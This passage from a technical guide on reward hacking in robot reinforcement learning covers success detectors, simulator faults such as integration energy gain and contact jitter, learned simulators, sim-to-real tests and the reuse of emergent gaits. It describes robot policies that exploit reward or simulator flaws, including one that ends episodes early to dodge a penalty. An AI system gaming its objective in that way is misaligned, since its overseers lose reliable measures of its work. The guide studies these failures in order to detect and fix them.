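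Automatic success detectors also make mistakes. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studied simulated episodes that a robot had flagged as successful, some of which had failed. A detector using only measurements of the robot's own movement could partly distinguish the failures from the successes, but it relied on speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which are too small for a real robot's sensors to detect. Checking a random sample of episodes by hand gives an estimate of a success detector's error rate.

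If the engineer uses the held-out measure to choose among many policies, they need to test the chosen policy on new episodes, just as they need to rerun a striking result from a sweep with new seeds. Checking the policy with a second measure also helps.

### Third check: plot the return against the outcome

Plotting both numbers throughout training shows when they part ways.

| Return | Held-out outcome | Likely meaning | How it can mislead |
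|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The reward is helping so far | Another failure may be rising too, or the outcome may fall later |
| Rises | Stays flat | The policy is collecting reward without doing the task | The outcome may be all-or-nothing, and the robot may still be learning the early steps |
| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking | The outcome may leave out something the designer also wants, such as safety |
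| Stays flat | Stays flat | Training has failed to find a better policy | The policy may have learned an exploit before the plot begins |

The second row needs particular care because an arm learning to reach for and grasp a brick keeps earning more reward for a long time before it stacks anything.

A plot that shows the proxy and the true reward rising together covers only the training done so far. In Pan and colleagues' Atari task, both rose at first, and then the true reward fell as training continued. An engineer who plans to use a larger network or train for longer should repeat the plot under those conditions. Separate curves for each seed are also more informative than an average, which can hide a run that collapsed.

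### Fourth check: repair the suspect term and retrain

In the last check, the engineer corrects the suspect term, keeps everything else the same and retrains with several seeds. If the behaviour disappears and the outcome improves, the faulty term was probably responsible. If the behaviour persists, another term may reward it, or the behaviour may be a good way to do the task. If the behaviour disappears but the outcome stays poor, the correction may have removed guidance that the robot needed, as happened when the football robot lost its small reward for forward speed and never learned to score.

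Scoring the old episodes under the repaired reward before retraining can prevent a wasted run. Luo and colleagues did this with their repair for Robometer. After each episode, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back where it started, rendered the images again and scored those. Wrong-drawer episodes now averaged 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27, and retraining hardly made them more common. When the team rendered the images again without moving anything, wrong-object failures still increased, so putting the objects back made the difference. This repair needs a simulator, because you can't reset only part of a real scene after every episode.

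The team also tried a more obvious fix, which was to give no reward whenever the robot moved an object that the instruction didn't mention. This failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers and lost their reward too. Scoring both successful episodes and exploits under the new reward would reveal this kind of mistake before training.

### A failure at one task may suit another

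People often reply that an exploit may still be useful for something else, and Krakovna and colleagues partly agree. They write that specification gaming is "a good sign" for someone developing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm has found a new way to reach the stated objective. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable and say there is no objective way to tell the two apart.

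The TARS-inspired robot is a plausible example. When the reward for heading towards the goal dominated the reward for spin, the robot hopped like a frog. The team list this both as a failed attempt at rolling and as a new gait they discovered. OpenAI trained an agent in a driving game to keep level with other cars. It would score badly in the game, which rewards overtaking, but it did what its trainers wanted.

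In the insulin task, a policy that spends more to keep the patient safer counts as a failure in one study and a success in another. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient with little money, with the cost of treatment as the true objective and health risk as the proxy. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, so they counted as misaligned. Laidlaw and colleagues treated health as the true objective and the cost of insulin as part of the flawed proxy.

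The definitions allow this because they compare the proxy with one particular true reward. Suppose the owner of the three-room house lets the attic to a lodger and now values a clean attic at 3 and the other rooms at 1 each. Cleaning only the attic is then worth 3, compared with 2 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. The policy that exploited the proxy is now the better of the two, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

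A finding of reward hacking rules out a behaviour for the original task. The behaviour may still be useful for other tasks, but the finding is not evidence that it is. People can imagine a use for almost any movement, so anyone proposing a new use should choose an outcome measure and a baseline for that use before testing it. For a robot that flips bricks by accident, the baseline should be a robot trained to flip them.

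## Checking whether the behaviour depends on the simulator

A movement can do what the designer wants in simulation and still be impossible on a real robot. If the robot is rewarded for distance and covers that distance in simulation, every check on the reward will pass, even if a fault in the simulated floor is pushing it along. The engineer has to test the simulator to rule out such a fault.

### How a time step creates energy

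A simulator moves time forward in small steps. Euler's method, the simplest way to do this, treats velocities and forces as constant during each step. Karl Sims used it to evolve virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, in work published in 1994. According to Lehman and colleagues, the method worked well for ordinary movements, but some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

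A weight on a spring shows where the extra energy can come from. Let $x$ be its position, $v$ its velocity, $h$ the time step and $\omega$ the speed of the oscillation (2π times the number of swings per second). Euler's method gives the new values as

$$x' = x + hv, \qquad v' = v - h\omega^2 x$$

The weight's energy is proportional to $v^2 + \omega^2x^2$. Substituting the new values, the cross terms cancel and leave

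$$v'^2 + \omega^2x'^2 = (1 + h^2\omega^2)(v^2 + \omega^2x^2)$$

A real spring without friction keeps the same energy, but this simulated one gains some at every step. With a step of one millisecond, a weight on the spring that oscillates once a second gains about 4% more energy each second. If it oscillates ten times a second, its energy grows about 51-fold each second. A simulated creature that pushes against water can turn this energy into forward motion, so a search that rewards only swimming speed will favour rapid twitching.

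Most current robot simulators use better rules. For example, if the simulator updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position, the spring's energy fluctuates but doesn't build up, provided the step is short enough.

### Faults in contacts and motors

Contacts are harder to simulate because forces change abruptly. When Sims evolved creatures to jump, some creatures knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together, which triggered a collision error that threw them into the air. In later work by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Soft robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the longer steps let their undersides sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate across the floor. The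 team fixed this with more damping, a larger minimum body size and a different rule for the time step.

A similar fault appeared in a modern simulator with a conventional learning algorithm. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.2-kilogram four-legged robot modelled on a standard simulated one. In early experiments, policies earned high rewards in the MuJoCo simulator by rapidly jittering the robot's feet, which moved it forward, but the physical robot could not reproduce this. The paper gives no scores for these runs, so the size of the advantage from jittering is unknown.

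They tested for the fault without training a policy, by sending high-frequency commands to the simulated motors and watching whether the robot slid along the floor. They then adjusted the softness and damping of the simulated contacts until it stopped.

They also slowed the simulated motors by adding a lag with a time constant of 0.12 seconds, because the simulated joints reacted too sharply to small errors. In the usual model of such a lag, a commanded movement of frequency $f$ shrinks to $1/\sqrt{1+(2\pi f\tau)^2}$ of its size, where $\tau$ is the time constant. The joint makes 80% of the commanded movement at one swing per second and 31% at four, so jittering becomes much less effective.

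Many simulators leave out the delays and limits of real motors. Training in these simulators tends to produce movements that are too aggressive or badly timed for the hardware, according to Bao, Peng and Zhou's (2025) review of two-legged robots, *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*.

### A fish that could flutter

Some simulators leave out physics on purpose to save time. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a soft robotic fish in a simulator that calculates the force of the water from the fish's current velocity alone. It has no wake and no memory of earlier strokes. Thrust in this model depends on the square of the tail's speed:

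$$F \propto (A \cdot 2\pi f)^2$$

where $A$ is the size of the stroke and $f$ its frequency. A 20-degree stroke once a second therefore gives the same thrust as a 2-degree flutter ten times a second. A real fish gets much of its thrust from the vortices it sheds, so there is no reason to expect the two to be equal in a pool.

When the policy controlled the motor angle directly, it learned to flutter. Limiting the motor's speed didn't help, because the policy could reach the same speed with smaller, more frequent strokes. The team instead let the policy choose six numbers describing a rhythmic stroke, with a ceiling of 4 strokes per second. They had fitted the water model to strokes of 1 to 4 per second, so the ceiling kept the policy within the measured range.

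Under the constrained policy, 97% of the tail's velocity power (the strength of its motion at each frequency) fell below 4 hertz, compared with 44% under the unconstrained one. The constrained policy then worked on the physical fish without further training and brought it within 5 centimetres of 11 of 22 undisturbed targets.

Maloney and colleagues never tried the fluttering policy in the pool, so they can't say that it would have failed, only that they had no measurements to support the simulator's predictions for fluttering. The policies they compared had also trained with different water and motor models. A drawback of the ceiling is that the policy can't discover a useful fast stroke, if one exists.

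### Learned simulators without examples of failure

Some teams replace the physics simulator with a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and commands, then uses its own predictions as inputs to predict further ahead. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines one such system, the Robotic World Model for the four-legged ANYmal D. Singh rebuilt the system from its published code and trained it on the released recording, which contains 200 seconds of simulated trotting and no falls.

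Policies trained inside three of the rebuilt simulators had imagined returns between 3.79 and 5.13, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the original released network, and at most one in 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. When Singh ran them in a MuJoCo model of the robot, each of the three policies fell in all 80 of its episodes, while the policy trained in the released network fell in 10%.

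The part of the network that predicts the end of an episode had no falls in its training data. Even when Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true run-up to a real fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. The failed policies also reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a walking policy released by the original team. This is a serious problem in the search for emergent behaviour, because a new way of moving will often take the robot outside the recorded data.

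Training a simulator on more data didn't fix the problem. Singh trained another one on 6 million steps of MuJoCo data, and it predicted MuJoCo's physics more accurately than the released network did at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. But when the original team's walking policy ran in the new simulator, the simulated robot fell in 39% of episodes, compared with none in the released network. An earlier version of the new simulator subtracted reward wherever its internal predictors disagreed, and the policy learned to end the episode immediately to avoid the penalty.

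Singh also fine-tuned the released network in small steps to make 18 variants. All 18 had lower prediction error 1 and 8 steps ahead, yet policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. The trusted walking policy's performance in each simulator was a better guide and had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well newly trained policies walked. Singh warns that this correlation may only reflect how far each variant had drifted from the released network. The audit also had no physical robot, so its "real" falls happened in another simulator, although the trusted policy fell there in only 1 of 80 episodes.

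### Six tests, from cheapest to dearest

In the first five tests, the engineer reruns the finished policy in simulation without retraining it. The engineer should check that the robot still makes the same movement and achieves the outcome, since either can change without showing up in the return.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller time step | Integration error is not the source, though the contact model may still be wrong | The behaviour depends on the step, or on contact settings tuned to it |
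| Added delay and sensor noise | The behaviour doesn't need instant, exact information | It needs better timing or sensing than the test allows, or the policy lacks training with delay and noise |
| Enforced motor limits | The motors can supply the forces and speeds, if the limits are accurate | The robot can't make the movement as learned, though a modified version might work |
| Physical parameters outside the training range | The policy tolerates some error in those parameters | It needs values within a certain range, which may or may not include the real ones |
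| Second physics engine | The behaviour doesn't depend on one engine's approximations, though both may omit the same thing | The engines differ in a way that matters, possibly in one setting |
| Hardware trials | The behaviour works on that robot in those conditions | Something differs from the simulation, but not necessarily the physics |

For the first test, the engineer halves the physics step, then halves it again, while sending the same number of commands per second. In the spring example, the energy of the fast swing would grow 51-fold per second at the original step, 7-fold at half the step and less than 3-fold at a quarter. A real skill should hardly change. The engineer can also compare the work done by the motors with the energy the robot gains. If a robot on level ground gains more energy than its motors supply, the extra energy is coming from the simulator.

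The physics time step can affect training as well as testing. *PhySA* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk with smoother joint movements. The standard simulation divides each 15-millisecond interval into five physics steps. Retraining with single steps of about 17 milliseconds raised average joint acceleration nearly fivefold over three seeds, although the policy issued commands at the same rate. Part of the increase may come from the measurement and not the gait, because the jolt when a foot lands becomes a spike in a long step instead of being spread over several short ones. Running each policy with both step lengths would separate the two effects. The result also means that a penalty on joint acceleration can have a very different effect at the same weight if the time step changes.

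Increasing the delay until the behaviour fails is more informative than testing one value, because the engineer can then compare the failure point with the robot's measured delay. The fish's motor responded about 14 milliseconds late, and one type of motor for the Open Ant lagged by a full time step, a lag that the simulation left out. If the behaviour fails at delays that occur on the real robot, the engineer can retrain with delay to find out whether the movement itself is the problem, as suggested earlier for the Go2's bound.

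Motor limits should come from measurements where possible. Maloney and colleagues measured their motor only after the pool trials and found that it was far weaker and slower than the simulated one. Correcting the model reduced its average error from 3.6 degrees to 1 degree.

The fourth test matters most when the policy has trained with domain randomisation. According to Bao and colleagues, randomisation ranges that are too narrow may not include the real robot, while very wide ones can produce cautious policies or make the task too hard to learn. One remedy is to widen the ranges gradually. Another is to measure what is measurable and randomise the rest, as was done with friction for some ANYmal controllers.

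Success within the range of simulator settings used in training shows only that training worked. Testing a policy outside that range shows whether its performance declines gradually or collapses just past the edge. But varying the settings cannot reveal physics that the simulator lacks. For example, Maloney and colleagues varied their water coefficients by 20% in training, and a fast flutter and a slow stroke still gave equal thrust at every setting.

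### What a second engine can reveal

A second engine may use different rules for contact, friction and integration, so it can expose faults that varying the parameters of one engine would miss. *UniLab* (2026) took policies trained in each of two simulators and ran them in the other, with 100 episodes per test and the original reward settings, so that any change came from the simulator. Walking, dancing and wall-flip policies passed, finishing every episode in both simulators. Shuttle-run policies did noticeably worse after the switch.

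A single simulator setting can make a policy fail. *SKooP* (2026) reports that the simulator Isaac Gym sets the inertia of the motors' spinning parts to zero by default, and that using zero in MuJoCo made a four-legged robot's policy fail. With a small positive value, none of the reported MuJoCo runs failed, although the robot followed turning commands less accurately. Someone who had tested only with zero might have rejected a workable behaviour.

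PhySA's engine swap is harder to interpret because the original improvement may not have been reliable. In MuJoCo, a single training run gave joint acceleration 59.5% lower than with an earlier method, but three new seeds gave a reduction of only 7.2%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.45). In IsaacLab, with the same task and body, the reduction was 2.2%, and it was about 1% when the weight on smoothness was increased 50- or 60-fold. The IsaacLab results therefore can't show that changing the engine removed the improvement. It is better to repeat a result with new seeds before testing it in a second engine.

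Fu, He and colleagues also tried the method on a different humanoid, the Unitree G1, in a different simulator. The reward gave a bonus for keeping the body above 1.1 metres, but the G1's standing height is 0.793 metres, so it never received the bonus. Correcting the threshold made training work normally, though the gait still wasn't significantly smoother. Because both the robot and the simulator had changed, we can't tell which was responsible for this result.

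Researchers sometimes use a second simulator in place of a robot. *SimEX* (2026) did this because repeated hardware runs were impractical, and it did not let its coding agent inspect the second simulator's code or internal state. Others use several engines during training. *PolySim* (2025) trains a humanoid policy in several simulators at once. *PaletteSim* (2026) learned contact behaviour from several engines and used it to train a walking policy for the G1. On the physical robot, that policy's average position error was 25.9% lower than that of a policy trained in one engine. Using several engines in training seems useful, but those engines can no longer serve as independent tests.

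### Reading a hardware trial

Lupu and colleagues ran a useful hardware test after they had corrected their simulator. They trained 2,304 policies without domain randomisation, chose ten with a wide range of simulated speeds, and ran each on the physical robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction, so none depended entirely on a simulator fault. But the fastest policy in simulation came only sixth on hardware. When a sweep produces thousands of policies, it therefore makes sense to test several good ones, not just the winner. (Cables sometimes caught the robot's legs, which may have affected the order.)

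A behaviour may fail on hardware for reasons other than inaccurate simulated physics. A policy may train with exact speeds and positions, while the real robot has to estimate them from noisy, delayed sensors. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) attributes most of the difficulty of transfer to motor behaviour and communication delays, and some to inaccurate ground contact. The cause can also be a software error. Singh found that the evaluation code for the Robotic World Model fed in each command one step late, which raised the model's one-step prediction error by 55%.

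The engineer can separate these causes by recording the real robot's joint movements and imposing them on the simulated robot. If the simulated body moves as the real one did, the contact model is probably adequate and the problem lies in the motors, sensors or software. If the simulated robot moves forward where the real one stayed in place, the contact model is wrong. Maloney and colleagues fit their water model in the same way, replaying recorded motor positions so that errors in the motor model couldn't affect the fit.

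A successful trial doesn't show that the simulator was right or that the behaviour will work elsewhere. The fish swam well despite the poor motor model and a mistake that raised its frequency ceiling from 4 to 6 hertz. It reached some targets almost directly behind it, but none of the four that were 90 to 120 degrees to one side, where it needed a tighter turn. It reached half the undisturbed targets in that session, but the team had placed the targets by hand, so that fraction doesn't estimate how often it would reach targets in other positions or pools.

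### How much realism to use while searching

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that making the simulator as realistic as possible from the start can prevent a robot from finding a behaviour at all, especially if the robot is large.

The argument concerns joint stiffness, the torque a motor applies for each degree of error in its position. The stiffness needed to hold up a robot of mass $m$ with limbs of length $L$ grows roughly as $mL$. If every length increases by a factor $c$, mass grows as $c^3$, so the stiffness needed grows as $c^4$. The maximum torque of the motors grows only with their volume, as $c^3$. A robot twice as tall therefore needs 16 times the stiffness but has 8 times the torque.

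During training, the robot explores through random changes to its target joint angles. On the taller robot, the same change uses twice the share of the available torque, so the motors reach their limits more often and the robot explores less effectively. On a light robot, random changes produce a stutter that quickly develops into steps. Lowering the stiffness makes learning easier on a heavy robot, but the learned behaviour transfers badly to hardware.

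Morgenstein and colleagues propose learning in an idealised simulator first. They trained a policy on a simplified model of Apollo, Apptronik's large humanoid robot, with low stiffness and no joint friction, delay, or limits on torque and speed. During this training, a second network learned to predict the robot's next pose. They then trained a new policy in a realistic MuJoCo model, rewarding it for matching the predicted poses, and ran it on the physical robot without further training. They report no comparison with a policy trained in the realistic model from the start, so their result shows that the method can work, but not that training in the realistic model alone would have failed.

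However, an idealised search will probably produce more movements that exploit simulator inaccuracies, as Kordos and colleagues' robot did when training left out its limits. The best compromise seems to depend on what the engineer leaves out. Motor limits and delays can be restored later, and a useful movement may survive in a modified form. But a simulated floor that wrongly adds energy can steer the whole search towards movements that have no realistic version.

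This suggests checking the simulator before training by using a smaller time step, counting energy and running the Open Ant's sliding test. The tests of delay, motor limits and unfamiliar parameters can wait until a promising behaviour appears. If the behaviour fails them, the engineer can retrain it in a realistic simulator before giving up on it. The final policy needs all the tests again, because retraining may have changed the movement.

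### Learning on the robot itself

Training on hardware avoids simulator artefacts because the robot's reward comes from movement under real physics. Trained this way, the Open Ant learned to walk in about an hour in all five trials with each of two algorithms. The team still used simulation to choose the settings for one of the algorithms from 100 candidates.

Training on hardware also introduces irregularities. The robot wore holes in its feet, and dust from the wooden floor gradually changed the friction. A leg broke in one trial, and people had to stop other trials to free the robot from its cables. Results also varied with the computer running the algorithm, because the time the computer took to choose an action affected when the robot read its sensors. A gait learned in these conditions may depend on worn feet or a particular delay, much as one learned in simulation may depend on a friction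 setting.

Training on hardware does not prevent reward hacking either. The Open Ant's reward came from an overhead camera that tracked a marker on its body, so a policy could in principle exploit tracking errors.

Running 25 reward configurations with five seeds each, at 80 minutes per run, would take a week without breaks. The robot's feet and the floor would wear during that time, so the engineer should run the configurations in random order. Otherwise, a change in gait caused by wear could look like an effect of the reward.

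## Measuring whether the behaviour is useful for other tasks

A behaviour can pass every check on the reward and the simulator and still be useless. A reuse test compares the behaviour, on a specific task, with what the engineer would otherwise have used. The right measurement depends on what the behaviour is for.

| Kind of use | What to measure | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Doing a named task directly | Success, speed or energy use on that task | The original policy and a simple hand-written controller |
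| Starting point for training | Training needed to reach a set success rate | Training from scratch and from the original policy |
| Component for a higher-level controller | Success of the whole system | The same system without that component |
| Reserve for damage or changed conditions | Performance after the change, including time spent searching | Carrying on with the original policy |
| Training data for a larger model | The model's success on new tasks | The same amount of less varied data |

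A behaviour can fail one of these tests and pass another. For example, a movement might water plants badly but still halve the time a robot needs to learn to water them well.

### Choosing among several gaits on unfamiliar ground

Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, trained a single policy for the four-legged Unitree Go1 that could trot, pronk, pace or bound. Eight extra inputs set the timing of the feet, the step frequency, the body's height and pitch, the width of the stance and the height of each step. The reward included terms for matching these inputs, so the gaits were not emergent. The study is still relevant to reuse because the team trained the robot only on flat ground, then tested it on other things. For comparison, they trained a policy without the extra inputs or their reward terms, which left it free to settle on one gait.

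In simulation with three seeds, the trot used 24 watts at 1 metre per second and the unconstrained policy used 35. At 3 metres per second they used 98 and 102 watts, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. Pronking and bounding used more power than the unconstrained policy at every speed, so having several gaits saves energy only if something picks the right one.

On simulated platforms up to 16 centimetres high, the robot stayed up for an average of 88% of a ten-second episode when trotting, half a second longer than the 83% for the unconstrained policy. It did almost as well when pacing, but stayed up for only 82% of the episode when pronking or bounding. The four gaits average about 85%, so much of the trot's advantage over the unconstrained policy comes from knowing which gait to use.

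In a clearer case, an operator lowered the physical robot's body to take it under a bar 22 centimetres off the ground. The unconstrained policy couldn't do this because it had settled on a fixed body height. However, the extra control made the robot worse at following speed commands on flat ground than it was with the unconstrained policy, especially when it had to run and turn quickly at the same time.

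Margolis and Agrawal relied on a person to choose the gait. By 2026 Bellegarda and Ijspeert had trained a second policy to choose among 11 gaits, which makes each gait a component of a larger system. We can test whether a component is useful by removing it and measuring the whole system again. If the system does equally well without the slow walk, the slow walk has no value in that system, however often the second policy selects it.

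### Saving behaviours before training overwrites them

In *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2021), the robots had no task. They were rewarded only for novelty, measured by how badly a network predicted the result of each movement. Such rewards shrink with repetition. Google DeepMind (2021) gives the example of an arm that keeps lifting a red cube until lifting brings so little reward that training overwrites the behaviour.

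The simulated arm, with nine joints including those in its fingers, could reliably pick up a cube after about 25,000 episodes. By 70,000, it was balancing cubes on their edges and corners. A simulated humanoid with 20 joints learned to balance within about 2,000 episodes, later swung its arms to take bigger steps, and eventually learned to sit down without falling. None of these behaviours was specified in the reward, so they were emergent.

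Groth and colleagues saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes. To test reuse, they trained a new policy to lift the red cube and gave it five of the copies as fixed skills that a higher-level controller could call on. They drew the copies from the first 10,000 episodes, the second 10,000 or the third, and ran five seeds for each. With copies from either of the later periods, the arm learned about as fast as with SAC-X, which used hand-designed extra rewards for reaching and moving the cube.

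This shows that saved behaviours can replace some hand-designed guidance. It is weaker evidence that they help with new tasks, because the arm had already begun lifting the red cube at around 15,000 episodes and was doing so steadily between 20,000 and 35,000. Some of the later copies therefore probably contained the skill that the new policy had to learn. The comparison also did not include an arm that learned to lift without help, so we can't tell how much training the copies saved. The team tested reuse only on the arm.

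The cost of finding the behaviour belongs in the calculation too. If $C$ is that cost, $N_0$ is the training a task needs from scratch and $N_1$ is the training it needs with the saved behaviour, then reuse over $k$ tasks pays when

$$k\,(N_0 - N_1) > C$$

Suppose the curious arm trains for 30,000 episodes, and starting from one of its saved copies then shortens training by 10,000 episodes per task. It takes three tasks to make up for the initial 30,000 episodes. An engineer with only one task would need fewer episodes to train for it directly.

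### Reserves for a damaged robot

When Cully and colleagues damaged their six-legged robot, it searched the map of about 13,000 gaits that MAP-Elites had built in simulation. It tried a promising gait, measured the speed, and updated the predicted speeds of that gait and similar ones. It repeated this until a gait reached at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any other gait.

The team tested the physical robot in six conditions, with five repeats for each of eight independently built maps, for a total of 240 experiments. They compared the results with those of a standard hand-designed gait that moves the legs in two groups of three.

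| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait chosen from the map (median, m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot typically needed about a minute and eight trials to find a working gait. The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline here because it wasn't designed for five legs. A more informative comparison removed the map of stored gaits and ran the same kind of search directly on the 36 numbers that define a gait. That search found no working gait, so the robot's recovery depended on the map. The exact descriptor seems to have mattered less, because results were similar when the team picked six descriptors at random from 63.

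More recent work shows that a varied repertoire doesn't always perform best. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* describes a four-legged Unitree A1 that learned a repertoire of varied gaits from five hours of experience on the physical robot. The researchers then disabled joints or whole legs and compared the repertoire with a single learned gait and with DOMiNiC, a method that keeps eight gaits, all close to the best one. The varied repertoire came first in five of nine simulated scenarios and three of five real ones. If the three methods were equally good, a given one would still come first in at least five of the nine simulated scenarios about 14% of the time, and the real results come from only two training runs. When a whole leg failed in simulation, the eight near-optimal gaits did better, so variety helps only if some of the varied gaits are good enough to use.

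A gait can also do well in a short trial and then deteriorate. Kim (2026) studied this weakness in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, using a simulated six-legged robot that chose among 24 gaits after losing a leg, losing part of a leg or having a leg's joints lock. Each trial lasted under a second or, if the gait looked promising, a second and a half. Nobody put the robot back on its feet between trials, so a bad gait could spoil the start of the next trial.

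Before the damage, Kim had run gaits for much longer in simulation and trained a model to predict how each would hold up. The robot used these predictions to choose what to try, then ran its final choice for three seconds. The score for that run is the fourth root of the product of four scores between 0 and 1, for speed, straightness, energy use and stability. One serious weakness therefore lowers the overall score considerably. A gait that scores 0.8 on three of them and 0.05 on the fourth gets 0.4 overall.

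Over 108 test cases, the method scored 0.106 higher than a baseline modelled on the approach of Cully and colleagues (95% interval 0.065 to 0.150), and it ended with a very poor gait (a score of 0.05 or less) 27.8 percentage points less often. Its advantage over a robot that kept its old gait was smaller, at 0.086 and 17.6 points. These differences imply that the baseline, even after trying ten gaits, scored about 0.02 lower than the robot that kept its old gait and ended with a very poor gait about 10 points more often.

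Searching through stored behaviours can therefore be worse than keeping the original policy, and a test can only show this if it includes that policy. The baseline differed from the earlier method because it chose from 24 gaits instead of 13,000, and all 24 were generated around the best gait for an intact robot. It also favoured gaits with uncertain predictions, while Kim's method avoided them. In Kim's ablations, avoiding these gaits was the clearest cause of the improvement, so the longer simulated runs may have contributed less.

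### Varied behaviour as training data

A fifth use has become more important as robots rely more on large vision-language-action models, which need to learn from many recorded movements. People usually supply these recordings by steering a robot remotely, and they tend to do each task in the same few ways. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce more recordings, but it tends to settle on a single way of doing each task.

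Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce*, tried to keep several ways of doing the same task. They sorted human demonstrations into three patterns, trained a small policy to imitate each one, and then improved each policy with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. For example, one policy turned a book clockwise to fit it into an upright holder, and another turned it anticlockwise. They gave no bonus for variety during reinforcement learning, because such a bonus can discourage the robot from entering unfamiliar states it must pass through to succeed.

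They recorded the policies on 90 simulated tasks and used the recordings to pretrain two large models, π0 and OpenVLA. They then briefly trained each model on human demonstrations of new tasks. The table gives average success on those tasks.

| Pretraining data | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, one pattern per task | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, three patterns per task | 16.5% | 16.7% |

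The middle row separates the effect of variety from the effect of more data. About four fifths of π0's total improvement came from pretraining on robot recordings of any kind, while two thirds of OpenVLA's came from the added variety. The benefit of variety also depended on what was new about the task. Variety raised OpenVLA's success rate from 19.1% to 34.2% when the goals changed, but only from 3.0% to 3.7% when the objects did. This seems reasonable, since recordings of a book turned two ways don't help a model recognise a bottle.

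Success rates below 20% are too low for practical work, but the comparison is still informative. The comparison lacks a model pretrained on the original human demonstrations, which would show whether the reinforcement learning was worth the effort. Because the three patterns came from people, the study also doesn't show that behaviours nobody demonstrated, such as those from a reward sweep, make good training data. Testing this would only require adding a model pretrained on such behaviours to the comparison.

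### Telling a general skill from a narrow one

One success on one new task says little about the next task. Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026), in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, give a definition that helps. They consider a known task, such as grasping a mug, whose exact requirements will become clear only later. The owner may want the robot to hold the mug by the handle, or an obstacle may block one side. The worth of a collection of behaviours $A$ is then

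$$U(A) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\mathbb{1}(A \text{ achieves } t)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the range of possible versions of the task and the bracket is 1 if the collection can do version $t$ and 0 otherwise. This is the chance that the collection can handle a version drawn at random. It also works for a collection of one.

The formula assumes that the robot can find the right behaviour in its collection. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* measured this ideal case by running every stored skill on the damaged robot in simulation and recording the best result. It separately measured how well the robot did when it had to search for a skill. If the best result is good but the search result is poor, the robot needs a better way to choose skills rather than more skills.

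Garrabé and colleagues compared collections of movements on four simulated tasks: grasping a mug, turning on a tap, opening a drawer and sliding a mug. A language model wrote the score, the success test and the measures of variety that guided the search. The team judged the collections by an expert's success test that the language model had not seen. With the same number of trials, the search guided by the language model's measures found more successful movements than one guided by an expert's measures. However, the team expect the expert-guided search to cover more distinct approaches if both run for longer.

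The number of successful movements is only a proxy for $U(A)$. For example, a thousand ways of gripping a mug by its body don't help with a task that requires holding it by the handle.

Tests for a gait might include slopes, gravel, carpet and gaps. Suppose a hopping robot crosses 90% of gaps but finishes only 50% of runs on each of the other surfaces, while the original walk crosses 40% of gaps and finishes 85% of runs elsewhere. Over the four surfaces, the hop averages 60% and the walk about 74%. The hop is worth keeping for gaps but is a poor replacement for walking. Neither the average nor the gap result alone would show both its value and its limits.

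The engineer should choose the family before testing and include conditions that played no part in choosing the behaviour. Kim did this by testing damage to three legs that had been intact during development, at new levels of friction. A policy for 12 joints can't run on a robot with 18, so the engineer can test the policy on different bodies by changing the mass and leg length of the same robot. Retraining on a different robot under the same reward tests whether the reward produces the behaviour there too.

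If the original policy does the new task equally well, the emergent behaviour has added nothing. If a ten-line program does as well, the behaviour may still be general, but there is no reason to use a neural network for it. A policy trained from scratch on the new task shows what the robot could do with the same amount of training on that task. An emergent behaviour will often perform worse than that policy, but it can still be worth having if it already exists and the other policy takes a week to train.

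### Would the rim-cleaning policy clean a rim?

The "rim cleaner" behaviour that van Buuren and colleagues found in their pouring study still needs to be tested on a dirty rim. The following test would show whether it can clean one.

The task is to remove residue from the top centimetre of a container's rim with one glass of water, without shifting the container by more than a centimetre. Because the simulator tracks individual particles, the researcher can coat the rim with 720 sticky ones, 20 in every 10 degrees of the circle, and measure the share removed:

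$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{residue left on the rim}}{\text{residue at the start}}$$

The amount of residue that ends up inside the container also matters, because it could get into someone's drink. So does the number of the rim's 36 sections that lose at least 80% of their residue, which shows whether the robot cleaned the whole rim or just one spot. The simulated scale is best left out of the measurement, because van Buuren reports that it often gave wrong readings in the first few seconds of contact. He also says the simulated liquid doesn't fully behave like a real one, so the researcher should first pour water over a real coated rim and adjust the simulated stickiness until the simulation removes a similar amount of residue.

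The test needs four comparisons:

- the ordinary pouring policy, trained with the baseline weights
- a hand-written controller that tips the glass to a fixed angle and moves it around the rim at constant speed
- a policy trained from scratch with $C$ as its reward, for as long as the others
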